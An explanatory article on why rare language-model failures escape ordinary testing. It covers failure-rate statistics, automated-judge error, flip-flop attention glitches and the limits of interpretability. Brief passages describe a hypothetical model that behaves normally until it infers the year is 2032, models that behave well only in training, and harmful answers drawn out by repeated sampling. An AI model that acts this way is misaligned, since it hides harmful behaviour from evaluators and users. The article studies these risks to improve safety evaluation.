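# Diagnosing rare failures in language models: from copy errors to harmful outputs

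## What makes a model failure rare, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A language model is a program that continues text, such as a question or a half-written document, by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one. Developers usually test a model before release by running a set of prompts through it and counting the bad answers. This works well for errors that occur once in a hundred answers. A rare failure is a wrong or harmful output that is too unlikely for such tests to reveal reliably.

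Rare failures matter because people use these models so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance will probably never show up in the test, but it will happen about a thousand times in every billion uses. It may be as harmless as a miscopied digit or as dangerous as working instructions for making a toxic gas.

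### Tokens, logits and attention

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists using weights learned in training. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations.

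In its final step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 10 points below the highest is therefore about 22,000 times less likely than the top token, but its probability is still above zero. The software then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and lowering it makes them less likely. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy sampling.

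Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. At the current position, the network computes a query, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values stored at those positions. If almost all the weight falls on one earlier token, attention copies the value stored there. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) note in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* that researchers designed attention for this kind of selective copying. In the paper's flip-flop task, a model must repeat the last bit written and ignore everything since, and Transformers occasionally get it wrong.

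A mechanistic explanation explains an output by the computations inside the network that produced it. "Most of the attention weight fell on a bit that should have had none, and this raised the wrong logit above the right one" is a mechanistic explanation, whereas "the model errs when the gap is long" only describes behaviour. A researcher can check the mechanistic explanation by shifting the weight back and seeing whether the answer changes.

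### Where the rarity comes from

Some failures are rare because the input that triggers them is rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that computes the current year from clues in its input, such as the dates on newspaper articles, and behaves normally unless the result is 2032. The model fails on every convincing document from 2032, but repeating a test that includes no such document will never expose the failure. Hilton points out that changing the dates on old articles may not help either, because other details would still indicate the true year.

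In other cases the prompt is ordinary, but the model rarely produces the failing output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass their training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when tested with one greedy answer each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. A single sample can mislead even when the outcomes are common. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer per prompt disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts.

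Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the prompts that people send. A rate of one in a million can therefore come from a model that always fails on one prompt in a million, or from a model that fails one time in a million on every prompt. An engineer who catches the first model failing can replay the prompt and reproduce the error every time. Replaying the prompt on the second model will almost certainly give a good answer, though the engineer can measure the small probability of a bad one on any prompt.

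Real models mix the two. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword the requests without adversarial intent, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, they estimated that probability at about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a paraphrase of it.

A failure can also be rare because it appears only in some training runs. The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so retraining with the same recipe and a different seed gives a different model, which may fail on different inputs. Liu and colleagues found that their Transformers' error on unusual sequences varied significantly between seeds, and even between successive snapshots of a single training run. Testing one finished model 10,000 times therefore covers only one outcome of the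 recipe, and the results apply to a retrained version only if the two models happen to share their faults.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a failure, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it. A million uses have a 63% chance of producing the failure, and three million have a 95% chance. When the chance of failure varies between prompts, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying together each prompt's chance of a good answer and subtracting the product from 1. The number of opportunities for failure, n, can also grow without more users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon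 models* reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. It also notes that a model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action when it works for longer.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when a test of n trials finds no failures. By convention, this limit is the largest p that would leave at least a 5% chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality based on a finite series of operations.

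If a language model has no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell which from this test. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass with a spotless record:

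| True failure rate | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur insists that the top row of the table is good news. A few hundred clean trials are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, so safety tests do have value. At the lower failure rates further down the table, a clean result gives the developer almost no information, because a safe model and a mildly unsafe one would both be likely to produce it.

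All of this assumes independent trials, which test sets seldom provide. Test writers tend to work from templates, so a model that handles one prompt well probably handles others from the same template well too. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the standard correction makes 10,000 prompts equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this as a rough guide.

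A failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. On one of the four, about half of the answers were bad. The card gives the number of bad prompts but not the number of bad answers, so readers can't calculate how often users would get a bad answer.

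Red-teamers deliberately search for the prompts most likely to provoke bad behaviour. Kaur calculates that if a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Those percentages are illustrative. To apply the calculation to a real campaign, a laboratory would have to measure the campaign's success rate on models it already knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories publish this figure.

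### When most alarms are false

In large tests, an automated judge, often a second language model, decides whether each output is a failure, and it can make mistakes. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Among a million outputs, it would flag all 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

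The same judge also greatly overestimates the failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate a judge reports as p·s + (1 − p)·f, where p is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless outputs it flags. When p is far below f, false positives make up most of the reported rate. In the example, the reported rate is about 1 in 990, a hundred times the true rate.

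Medical screening has the same difficulty. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test has no false positives, every positive result is real, but if it wrongly flags 1 in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are real. Making the test also miss a tenth of the true cases lowers that figure only to 4.5%. Language models used as checkers run into this problem even when the errors they look for are much more common. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that verify citations, finds that if 2% of entries are bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms.

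Judge error could account for some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues report, a limitation they acknowledge. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 draws per request, flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, compared with 74.0% for Llama. Unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, most of the requests in Llama's 74.0% did get a harmful answer.

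People can read the 1,010 flagged outputs and throw out the false ones, but nobody will read the other 998,990 to look for failures that the judge missed. Those misses also weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, 10,000 trials with no flagged failures bound the failure rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

### When the inputs change

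A model's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in ten million test prompts, so the failure rate in testing is one in ten million. If users' habits later change and that kind of prompt grows to one in a hundred, the failure rate rises to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those met in use. Hilton's imaginary model is an extreme case, in which the failure is practically absent from all tests run before 2032 and becomes the normal behaviour that year.

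The rule of three does not help here, because its bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Forecasts from test data have the same limitation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that a forecast will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Test sets do differ from ordinary use. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some of that difference is deliberate, because the test prompts imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

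One remedy is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that takes past conversations, stripped of identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The test inputs are then much closer to those the model will receive in use, at least while people's habits stay the same. But failures that are rare in use will also be rare in the test, so a limited sample can still miss them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) objects that the method loses resolution once events become rare enough, and OpenAI considers targeted tests better for severe, low-prevalence risks.

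Targeted tests, however, only check for failures that someone has thought of. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of a specified catastrophe even when sampling never produces one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives distribution shift as one motive, either because an attacker chooses the inputs or because a model behaves well only in training. A one-in-a-billion probability on current inputs may be the only warning of a failure that will be common when the inputs change.

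When a test finds no failures, a developer can still examine the logits of the tokens the model didn't choose, the activations behind them, and the prompts on which the model came close to failing. It is much less clear whether these can substitute for the missing failures, and how much anyone can learn about a failure from few or no examples of it.

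## How often do Transformers fail to copy one remembered bit?

Remembering one bit is trivial for a computer, and so is checking the answer. A program can generate any number of test strings with their correct answers, so researchers don't need a fallible judge. Liu and colleagues trained thousands of Transformers on the flip-flop task and tested them on such strings to look for errors far too rare for an ordinary test to reveal.

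### Write, ignore, read

A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit after it and erases the previous one. The instruction i (ignore) comes before a random bit that changes nothing. After r (read), the model has to give the stored bit. Every string begins with a write and ends with a read, for example:

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r ?

The first write stores 0, and the ignored 1 has no effect. The second write replaces the 0 with a 1, and the two ignored zeros don't change it, so the answer is 1. A model would get this wrong if it repeated the latest bit, the first bit written, or the most common bit in the string.

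The name "flip-flop" comes from the electronic circuit that stores one bit. Longer computations often require the same kind of memory. Someone adding two numbers has to remember whether to carry a one, and someone reading a program has to remember a variable's current value. Liu and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, combinations of flip-flops can simulate a wide class of machines with finite memory.

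They also prove that a Transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do the task for any fixed string length. The first layer marks the token right after each write. The second layer puts nearly all its attention on the latest marked token and copies the bit there. A larger Transformer that makes mistakes therefore has the capacity to do the task correctly, but training hasn't produced a solution that works on every string.

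### Making rare strings common

The training strings were 512 symbols long, which makes 256 instructions with one bit each. Apart from the fixed first and last instructions, each had an 80% chance of being an ignore, a 10% chance of being a write and a 10% chance of being a read. The baseline Transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters (the adjustable weights), and it trained on 160,000 strings. Counting all the variations on this baseline, Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers. They used three test sets:

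| Test set | Share of ignore instructions | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

In a sparse string, the model may have to look back past hundreds of irrelevant symbols. In a dense string, it has to pick out the latest of more than a hundred writes. Both kinds of string can occur in training but are very unlikely.

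The probability that an ordinary string has no write in the last 100 instructions before the final read is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so only about four of the 160,000 training strings would end this way. For a sparse string, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model that got 1% of these long-gap reads wrong, and everything else right, would fail on about 1 in 270 final reads in the sparse set but only 1 in 3.8 million in ordinary strings. The models' error rates on the sparse and dense sets are therefore much higher than they would be on strings like those they trained on.

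### A long tail of errors

Except for a few that had not learned the task properly, the finished models made no errors on the ordinary test set. By the rule of three, with no errors in 26,508 reads, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 9,000.

The baseline Transformer got most sparse reads right but made scattered mistakes on both the sparse and dense sets. Liu and colleagues found that the models' errors occurred at a variety of distances from the bit to be copied, so the errors don't fit a simple rule such as "the model fails when the bit is more than 100 instructions back".

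To see why retraining changed the error rate so much, the researchers trained 25 models, one for each combination of five sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data. Changing either the weights or the ordering changed the results. Errors on unusual strings also rose and fell during training after errors on the ordinary test had settled at zero, so a developer who watched only the ordinary test could not have known when to stop training.

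Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches. With greedy sampling, the errors occur on rare inputs, and the inputs that cause them vary between training runs.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an older, recurrent type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters on a twentieth as many strings as the baseline Transformer. It made no errors on the sparse or dense set in any of 100 runs. An LSTM can keep the stored bit in memory until a new write replaces it, so it doesn't have to search for the latest write.

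### Attempts to remove the errors

Training models 3 or 10 times as much helped only a little, with fewer errors on sparse strings but more on dense ones. Varying the network's size from 46,000 to 101 million parameters had no consistent effect.

Some changes to the training method did much better. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropping half the numbers that represent the input tokens cut errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100.

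Attention sharpening adds a penalty when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. One version penalises the entropy of the attention weights,

H = −Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ,

where αⱼ is the weight on token j. The entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token, and about 4.6 when it is spread evenly over 100. The sharpening penalties reduced errors by about an order of magnitude, though a sharply focused head can still focus on the wrong write.

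Fixed position encodings, which represent each token's position and don't change in training, reduced errors on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones. Liu and colleagues had extreme difficulty finding a setting that reliably improved both. Their best models still made errors even after they tuned dropout, sharpening and position encodings together.

Liu and colleagues did not try having the model write down the stored bit as it goes, which would shorten the distance attention has to cover. Earlier work had shown that this helps on long synthetic strings, but they suspect that glitches would remain, because a single written step can contain a flip-flop.

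Training on the rare strings themselves was by far the best remedy. When trained on an equal mix of sparse, dense and intermediate strings, the baseline Transformer made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and 6 of 25 runs showed no errors.

Those six models may still make errors. The rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1 in 118,000 on each model's error rate on sparse reads, and a model that failed on one sparse read in a million would have a 70% chance of passing the test. If all 25 models failed on one sparse read in 250,000, about six would pass by luck. The models' error rates probably differ, but the number of clean runs can't show whether any model is perfect. The bound also assumes that reads are independent, although dense strings contain more than a hundred each, and it doesn't cover longer strings or other mixes of instructions.

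The same caution applies to each LSTM, but the 100 error-free runs are stronger evidence about the training procedure. By the rule of three again, at most about 3% of LSTM training runs would produce a model that fails this test. Of the 25 Transformers trained on rare strings, 19 failed it.

### How varied data changes what a model learns

Training on rare strings could help just by supplying missing examples. Varied data can also change the method a network learns, as *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed with a different copying task. In that task, a trigger token appears in a string, followed by an output token, and the model has to give the same output when the trigger appears again.

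In the training strings, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the first output and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the output to copy is at position ℓ + 2, so a model can learn to copy the token about halfway back. It can also learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, using an attention pattern called an induction head. Both methods score 100% on the training strings, but copying from halfway back fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

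Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training strings with the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of strings with filler length ℓ. If all strings have the same filler length, R is 1. If lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, R is about 0.14. The researchers prove that a simplified one-layer Transformer learns the induction head when R is low enough and the positional shortcut when R is too high. The reason is that each filler length supports a different positional rule, whereas strings of every length support the same rule about the trigger. Using many different triggers divides up the evidence for that second rule, so the data then has to be more varied.

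The proof covers one large training step on each of two weight matrices, so it may not describe the full training of a six-layer model. A positional shortcut would also fail whenever the two lengths differ, but the flip-flop models got most unusual strings right. The result gives a reason to vary training data but doesn't explain the scattered errors.

### Newer Transformers on the same task

Most recent language models represent position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which adjusts the match between two tokens according to the distance between them. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces an alternative in which the adjustment also depends on the tokens in between, so a later write can weaken the match with an earlier one. The paper gives these flip-flop error rates for small one-layer models:

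| Model | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

The top three models have not learned the task. They often fail on ordinary strings and do only slightly better than guessing on sparse ones. This may be because one standard layer is too few, as the two-layer construction by Liu and colleagues suggests. PaTH comes much closer to solving the task, but its error rate on sparse strings is still about one in a million.

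*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested four-layer models based on the design of Llama 3. A string counted as correct only if the model got all of it right, so the scores aren't comparable with error rates per read. The RoPE model got every ordinary and dense string right but only 72.8% of sparse ones. A model with no position encoding got 99.97% of sparse strings right but only 0.15% of dense ones. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Liu and colleagues found.

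Opper and colleagues attribute these errors to how attention combines a token's content with its position. Their mechanism, threshold relative attention, first discards every token whose match with the query falls below a threshold. It then measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens, and favours the nearest. In a flip-flop string, it can discard everything except the writes and pick the latest one, no matter how many ignored bits follow.

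A Transformer with the new mechanism scored 100% on all three test sets, and the researchers believe it is the first to solve the benchmark fully. But they trained it only four times, and four successes in four runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the same 95% convention as the rule of three. On a harder task, the model had to find the symbol next to the first or last appearance of a trigger in strings up to ten times longer than those in training. Its accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 100%, depending on the instruction.

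*First Passage Attention* (2026) reports 15 runs for each of six models on flip-flop strings of length 256. Four models succeeded in every run and two in none. A run counted as a success if its error rate was at most 1%, so successful runs could have differed a hundredfold in how often they failed, even though the results look far more consistent than those from 2023.

### Where recurrent networks do worse

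The LSTM's perfect result doesn't extend to copying in general. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) had models copy whole strings of random letters. A flip-flop string requires one bit of memory at any length, but the LSTM has to store an entire random string before it starts to copy, which takes about 1,410 bits for 300 letters.

A recurrent network's memory has a limited number of possible states, S, and each state leads to one output string. If the alphabet has D letters, there are Dᴸ strings of length L, so the network must fail to copy at least a fraction 1 − S/Dᴸ of them. A Transformer avoids this limit because it stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the string.

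In the experiments, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn to copy as the best network with a fixed-size memory. The LSTM never learned to copy strings of 300 letters. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens for the LSTM and Mamba, a newer network with a fixed-size memory. The Transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

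Limited memory is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers estimate that a memory of 1,000 ordinary computer numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A recurrent network can have enough memory for a long string and still not learn to store it.

The Transformers also had a rare failure on this task. To choose each letter, they found where the last few letters of their copy appeared in the original string and wrote the letter that followed. If the same few letters appear twice in the original, the model can continue from the wrong place. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the chance of a repeated run of n letters in a random string is below L²/Dⁿ. For 300 letters, this bound is about 0.8% when n is 5 and 1 in 90,000 when n is 7. Strings with long repeats are therefore rare but should cause errors, and the trained models did fail on them.

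Networks with a fixed-size memory can also learn the wrong rule. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) adds an instruction that restores the previously stored bit, and tests a two-layer state space model from the same family as Mamba. The model often flipped the current bit instead of restoring the previous one. Flipping works after writing 0 and then 1, but after writing 1 twice it gives 0 when the correct answer is 1. On strings with many undo instructions, the model got only 41.1% right, which the paper treats as worse than guessing.

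### From flip-flops to hallucinations

Language models sometimes contradict the text they are given, an error known as a closed-domain hallucination. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that attention glitches cause some of these errors.

As a first check, they put the flip-flop task into English. "Alice turns the light on" was a write, "Bob eats a banana" was an ignore, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". They tested five existing language models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on 500 strings at each length. The larger models did better, and those with around 10 billion parameters could do the task but still made occasional errors. All five got worse as the strings grew longer. The models had not been trained on the task, so some of their errors may come from misunderstanding it.

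Liu and colleagues did not test the hypothesis itself in the study. They explain that they could not control the language models' training data, and that it is hard even to say which part of a large network should count as its flip-flop. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to find a case where a model contradicts its prompt, identify the attention heads that fetched the wrong item, and show that fetching the right one corrects the answer.

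Comparisons between whole models give weaker and mixed evidence. *PaTH Attention* also reports on language models with 760 million parameters. On RULER, a set of tests of how well models use long texts, PaTH scored 44.6 at a length of about 4,000 tokens, the Forgetting Transformer 41.6 and RoPE 35.7, which is the same order as on sparse flip-flops. But when the models had to look up entries in a phone book of similar length, the Forgetting Transformer scored 38.5 and PaTH only 20.8. This reverses their order on sparse flip-flops, where the small Forgetting Transformer failed on over a third of reads and the small PaTH model on almost none.

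## Why does looking inside the network not settle why a copy failed?

Researchers can read every number that a Transformer computes while it copies a bit, so it may seem that they could simply look up what went wrong. That would work for the two-layer network that Liu and colleagues designed by hand. Its second layer gives position j in a string of length T the score

c × (m + j/T),

where m is 1 for a write instruction and the bit after it, and 0 for everything else. Every written bit therefore scores higher than every ignored one, and the latest written bit scores highest of all. The constant c is large enough to put nearly all the attention on that bit. If this network ever made a mistake, its attention weights would show where the wrong bit came from.

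To make trained networks easier to study, Liu and colleagues reduced the task to three symbols: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. After each symbol, the network must output the stored bit. A single attention head can do this by attending only to the latest write. The trained networks they examined, however, had up to six layers of eight heads, and without special training many of those 48 heads spread their attention over several tokens, in patterns with no obvious link to the task. Even networks with only one head gave correct answers while also attending to tokens other than the latest write.

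A head can spread its attention without making an error, because if it attends only to writes that carry the right bit, their average is still that bit. Attention weights are also a poor measure of influence, because some of the values they multiply have almost no effect. Liu and colleagues found a network that put more attention on a wrong token than on the right one and still gave the right answer. Once they took the size of the values into account, the right token had the largest effect. Since misplaced attention also occurs behind right answers, an engineer who finds it behind a wrong answer can't assume that it caused the error.

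### Short memory, diluted attention and wrong positions

The simplest explanation, a short memory, does not fit the results. A network that used only the last n tokens would have to guess whenever the latest write came earlier than that. Its accuracy would fall with distance, as the trained networks' accuracy tends to, but it would get about half of all long-distance reads wrong. The trained networks got most of them right, and they also made errors on dense strings, where the latest write is usually only a few tokens back.

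Attention can also become diluted. The softmax function gives every position some share of the attention, so the right position loses more to its competitors in a long text than in a short one. If it scores g points above each of the other N − 1 positions, its share is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)e⁻ᵍ).

Liu and colleagues prove that a network's weights put a ceiling on g, so this share must shrink towards zero as the text grows.

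For example, suppose the right position scores 8 points above all the others. It gets 85% of the attention among 512 positions but only 27% among 8,192. Suppose also that every other position carries a 0 or a 1, and the network outputs whichever bit gets more total attention. The copy can't fail among 512 positions, even if all the others carry the opposite bit. Among 8,192, it fails only if more than about 68% of the others carry the opposite bit. If those bits are random, that almost never happens, because 68% is about 33 standard deviations from an even split. The copy fails only in an unusual context, such as a very long run of ignored bits that all contradict the stored one.

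Dilution doesn't have to affect the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can learn to give ignored tokens values that cancel out, so that only the writes contribute to the average. A later step, layer normalisation, then restores the average to its usual size. But the other writes would still compete for attention. A dense test string has about 115 writes and a training string has about 26, so dilution is a more plausible cause of errors on dense strings than on sparse ones.

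If dilution were the main problem, sharper scores should solve it. To keep the same share of attention in a text 16 times as long, the right position would need to increase its lead by ln 16, or about 2.8 points. A network could do this by multiplying its scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. Liu and colleagues tried other fixed multipliers, and the errors persisted. The threshold mechanism of Opper and colleagues, which ignores weak matches altogether, removed the errors in their tests. But it also changes how the network measures distance, so either change could explain its success.

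A head can also attend confidently to the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer network that represents each token's position as a number proportional to its place in the text. The attention score from position i to position j then includes a term k·i·j, where the constant k depends on the network's weights. The other terms grow at most linearly with the text length T.

When a string's only write is at the start, attention from the last position gives that write kT from this term and gives the last token, which carries no bit, kT². If k is positive, the last token will outscore the write once the string is long enough. If k is negative, the term lowers the score of a recent write near the end by roughly |k|T², so an outdated write at the start will eventually outscore it. The network can work at every length only if k is exactly zero. A small nonzero k may do no harm at the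 lengths used in training, so training may never remove it.

The researchers saw this kind of drift in a one-layer network trained on strings of 500 symbols. They gave it a longer string, with two writes near the start followed by 800 symbols that changed nothing. Attention went to the latest write at first, then drifted until, by the end, it was entirely on recent tokens that carried no information about the bit.

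The proof covers one layer and one kind of position encoding, and the drift appeared on strings longer than those in training. The six-layer models in the main experiments made errors on strings of the training length, with several kinds of position encoding. Confident attention to the wrong position has been shown to make copying fail, but it is unclear how many of those errors it explains. Liu and colleagues think several causes may be entangled in the same network, and they don't estimate how much each contributes.

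### What sharpening revealed

Attention sharpening, the training penalty on spread-out attention, made the networks much easier to interpret. In a six-layer network trained this way, one head in the first layer matched the ideal pattern exactly. Penalising only the first layer was enough to sharpen attention in the later layers too. Sharp attention helps diagnosis in a network with a single head, because a researcher can rule out that the head copied anything from a token whose attention weight is practically zero.

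Some of the remaining errors were of a new kind. One sharpened network attended to the first write in the string instead of the latest. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because each position can attend only to earlier ones. A write near the start is visible from almost every position, so attending to it gives the right answer more often during training than attending to a late one. The networks made this error more often when half the training symbols were writes than when only a tenth were.

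In the sharpened network, a researcher can easily see that the head attended to the wrong write. But this doesn't explain why training produced weights that scored that write highest, or show which other strings will cause the same error.

### Different networks for the same task

Part of the difficulty is that a model can do the task in many ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets such as [()]. To choose the next closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets and check the top one, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do the same. The flip-flop task is a simple special case of this bracket-matching problem.

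Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer Transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. Every network chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the trained attention patterns differed by about 2.2 on a measure where completely random patterns differ by 2.85 on average.

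They also proved that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. This works if the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel, leaving only the unmatched ones. When the researchers kept attention uniform and trained the rest of the network, it scored over 99%. Its attention weights contain no information about the brackets, so nobody could use them to find out why it made a mistake.

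Looking at a single weight matrix may be no better. Wen and colleagues prove that two networks inside a large enough random network can share any given matrix and still compute different things. They stress that their results concern methods that examine one component at a time, and that researchers may still understand a particular network by tracing its whole computation.

Their own results support this. The rule that matched brackets must cancel out describes the network as a whole, and networks that came closer to satisfying it did better on strings around 16 times as long as those in training. Penalizing violations during training improved accuracy on these strings. The researchers found a useful diagnosis without assigning a role to each head.

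Networks can learn to copy in different ways, so an explanation of a copy error in one trained network may not apply to the next. A single network can also contain several working solutions. If two heads both fetch the stored bit, switching off either one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. With two such heads, an error might occur only on the rare strings where both go wrong.

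### Explanations that are right on average

Researchers who trace a whole computation usually describe it as a circuit, a set of components and connections that performs a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, they run the network but replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit, often with outputs from a different input. If the network still behaves as before, the circuit is faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from completeness, which requires the circuit to include every path important to the output. Researchers often measure faithfulness by averaging a quantity over many inputs, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

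An explanation can be accurate on average and still miss every failure. Suppose a network makes one copy error in 100,000 reads. The explanation that it copies the latest write predicts its answer 99.999% of the time but is wrong about every error. A more detailed explanation that matches the network on 99% of reads would still leave 1,000 reads unexplained for each error, and those unexplained reads could include all the errors.

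uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, therefore looked for the inputs on which circuits do worst. They tested three circuits that other researchers had found in small language models. The IOI circuit (short for indirect object identification) completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the right name. The docstring circuit picks the next parameter to describe in a piece of Python code, and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year.

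For each task, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs and compared the circuit with the full model on all million pairs. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
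| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These averages are high partly because the test was stricter than the original tests. In the original IOI research, for example, the replacement sentence had the same place and object as the real one. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso restored such restrictions, the mean for IOI fell to 0.59, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that mean.

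In the worst pair in the table, the full model confidently answered "Tiffany". The circuit's top choice was "them", and its third choice was "Daniel", a name from the replacement sentence. The researchers suspect that components outside the IOI circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, though four of those six use the same sentence. If the suspicion is right, the circuit leaves out a part of the network that has little effect on average but a large effect on certain inputs.

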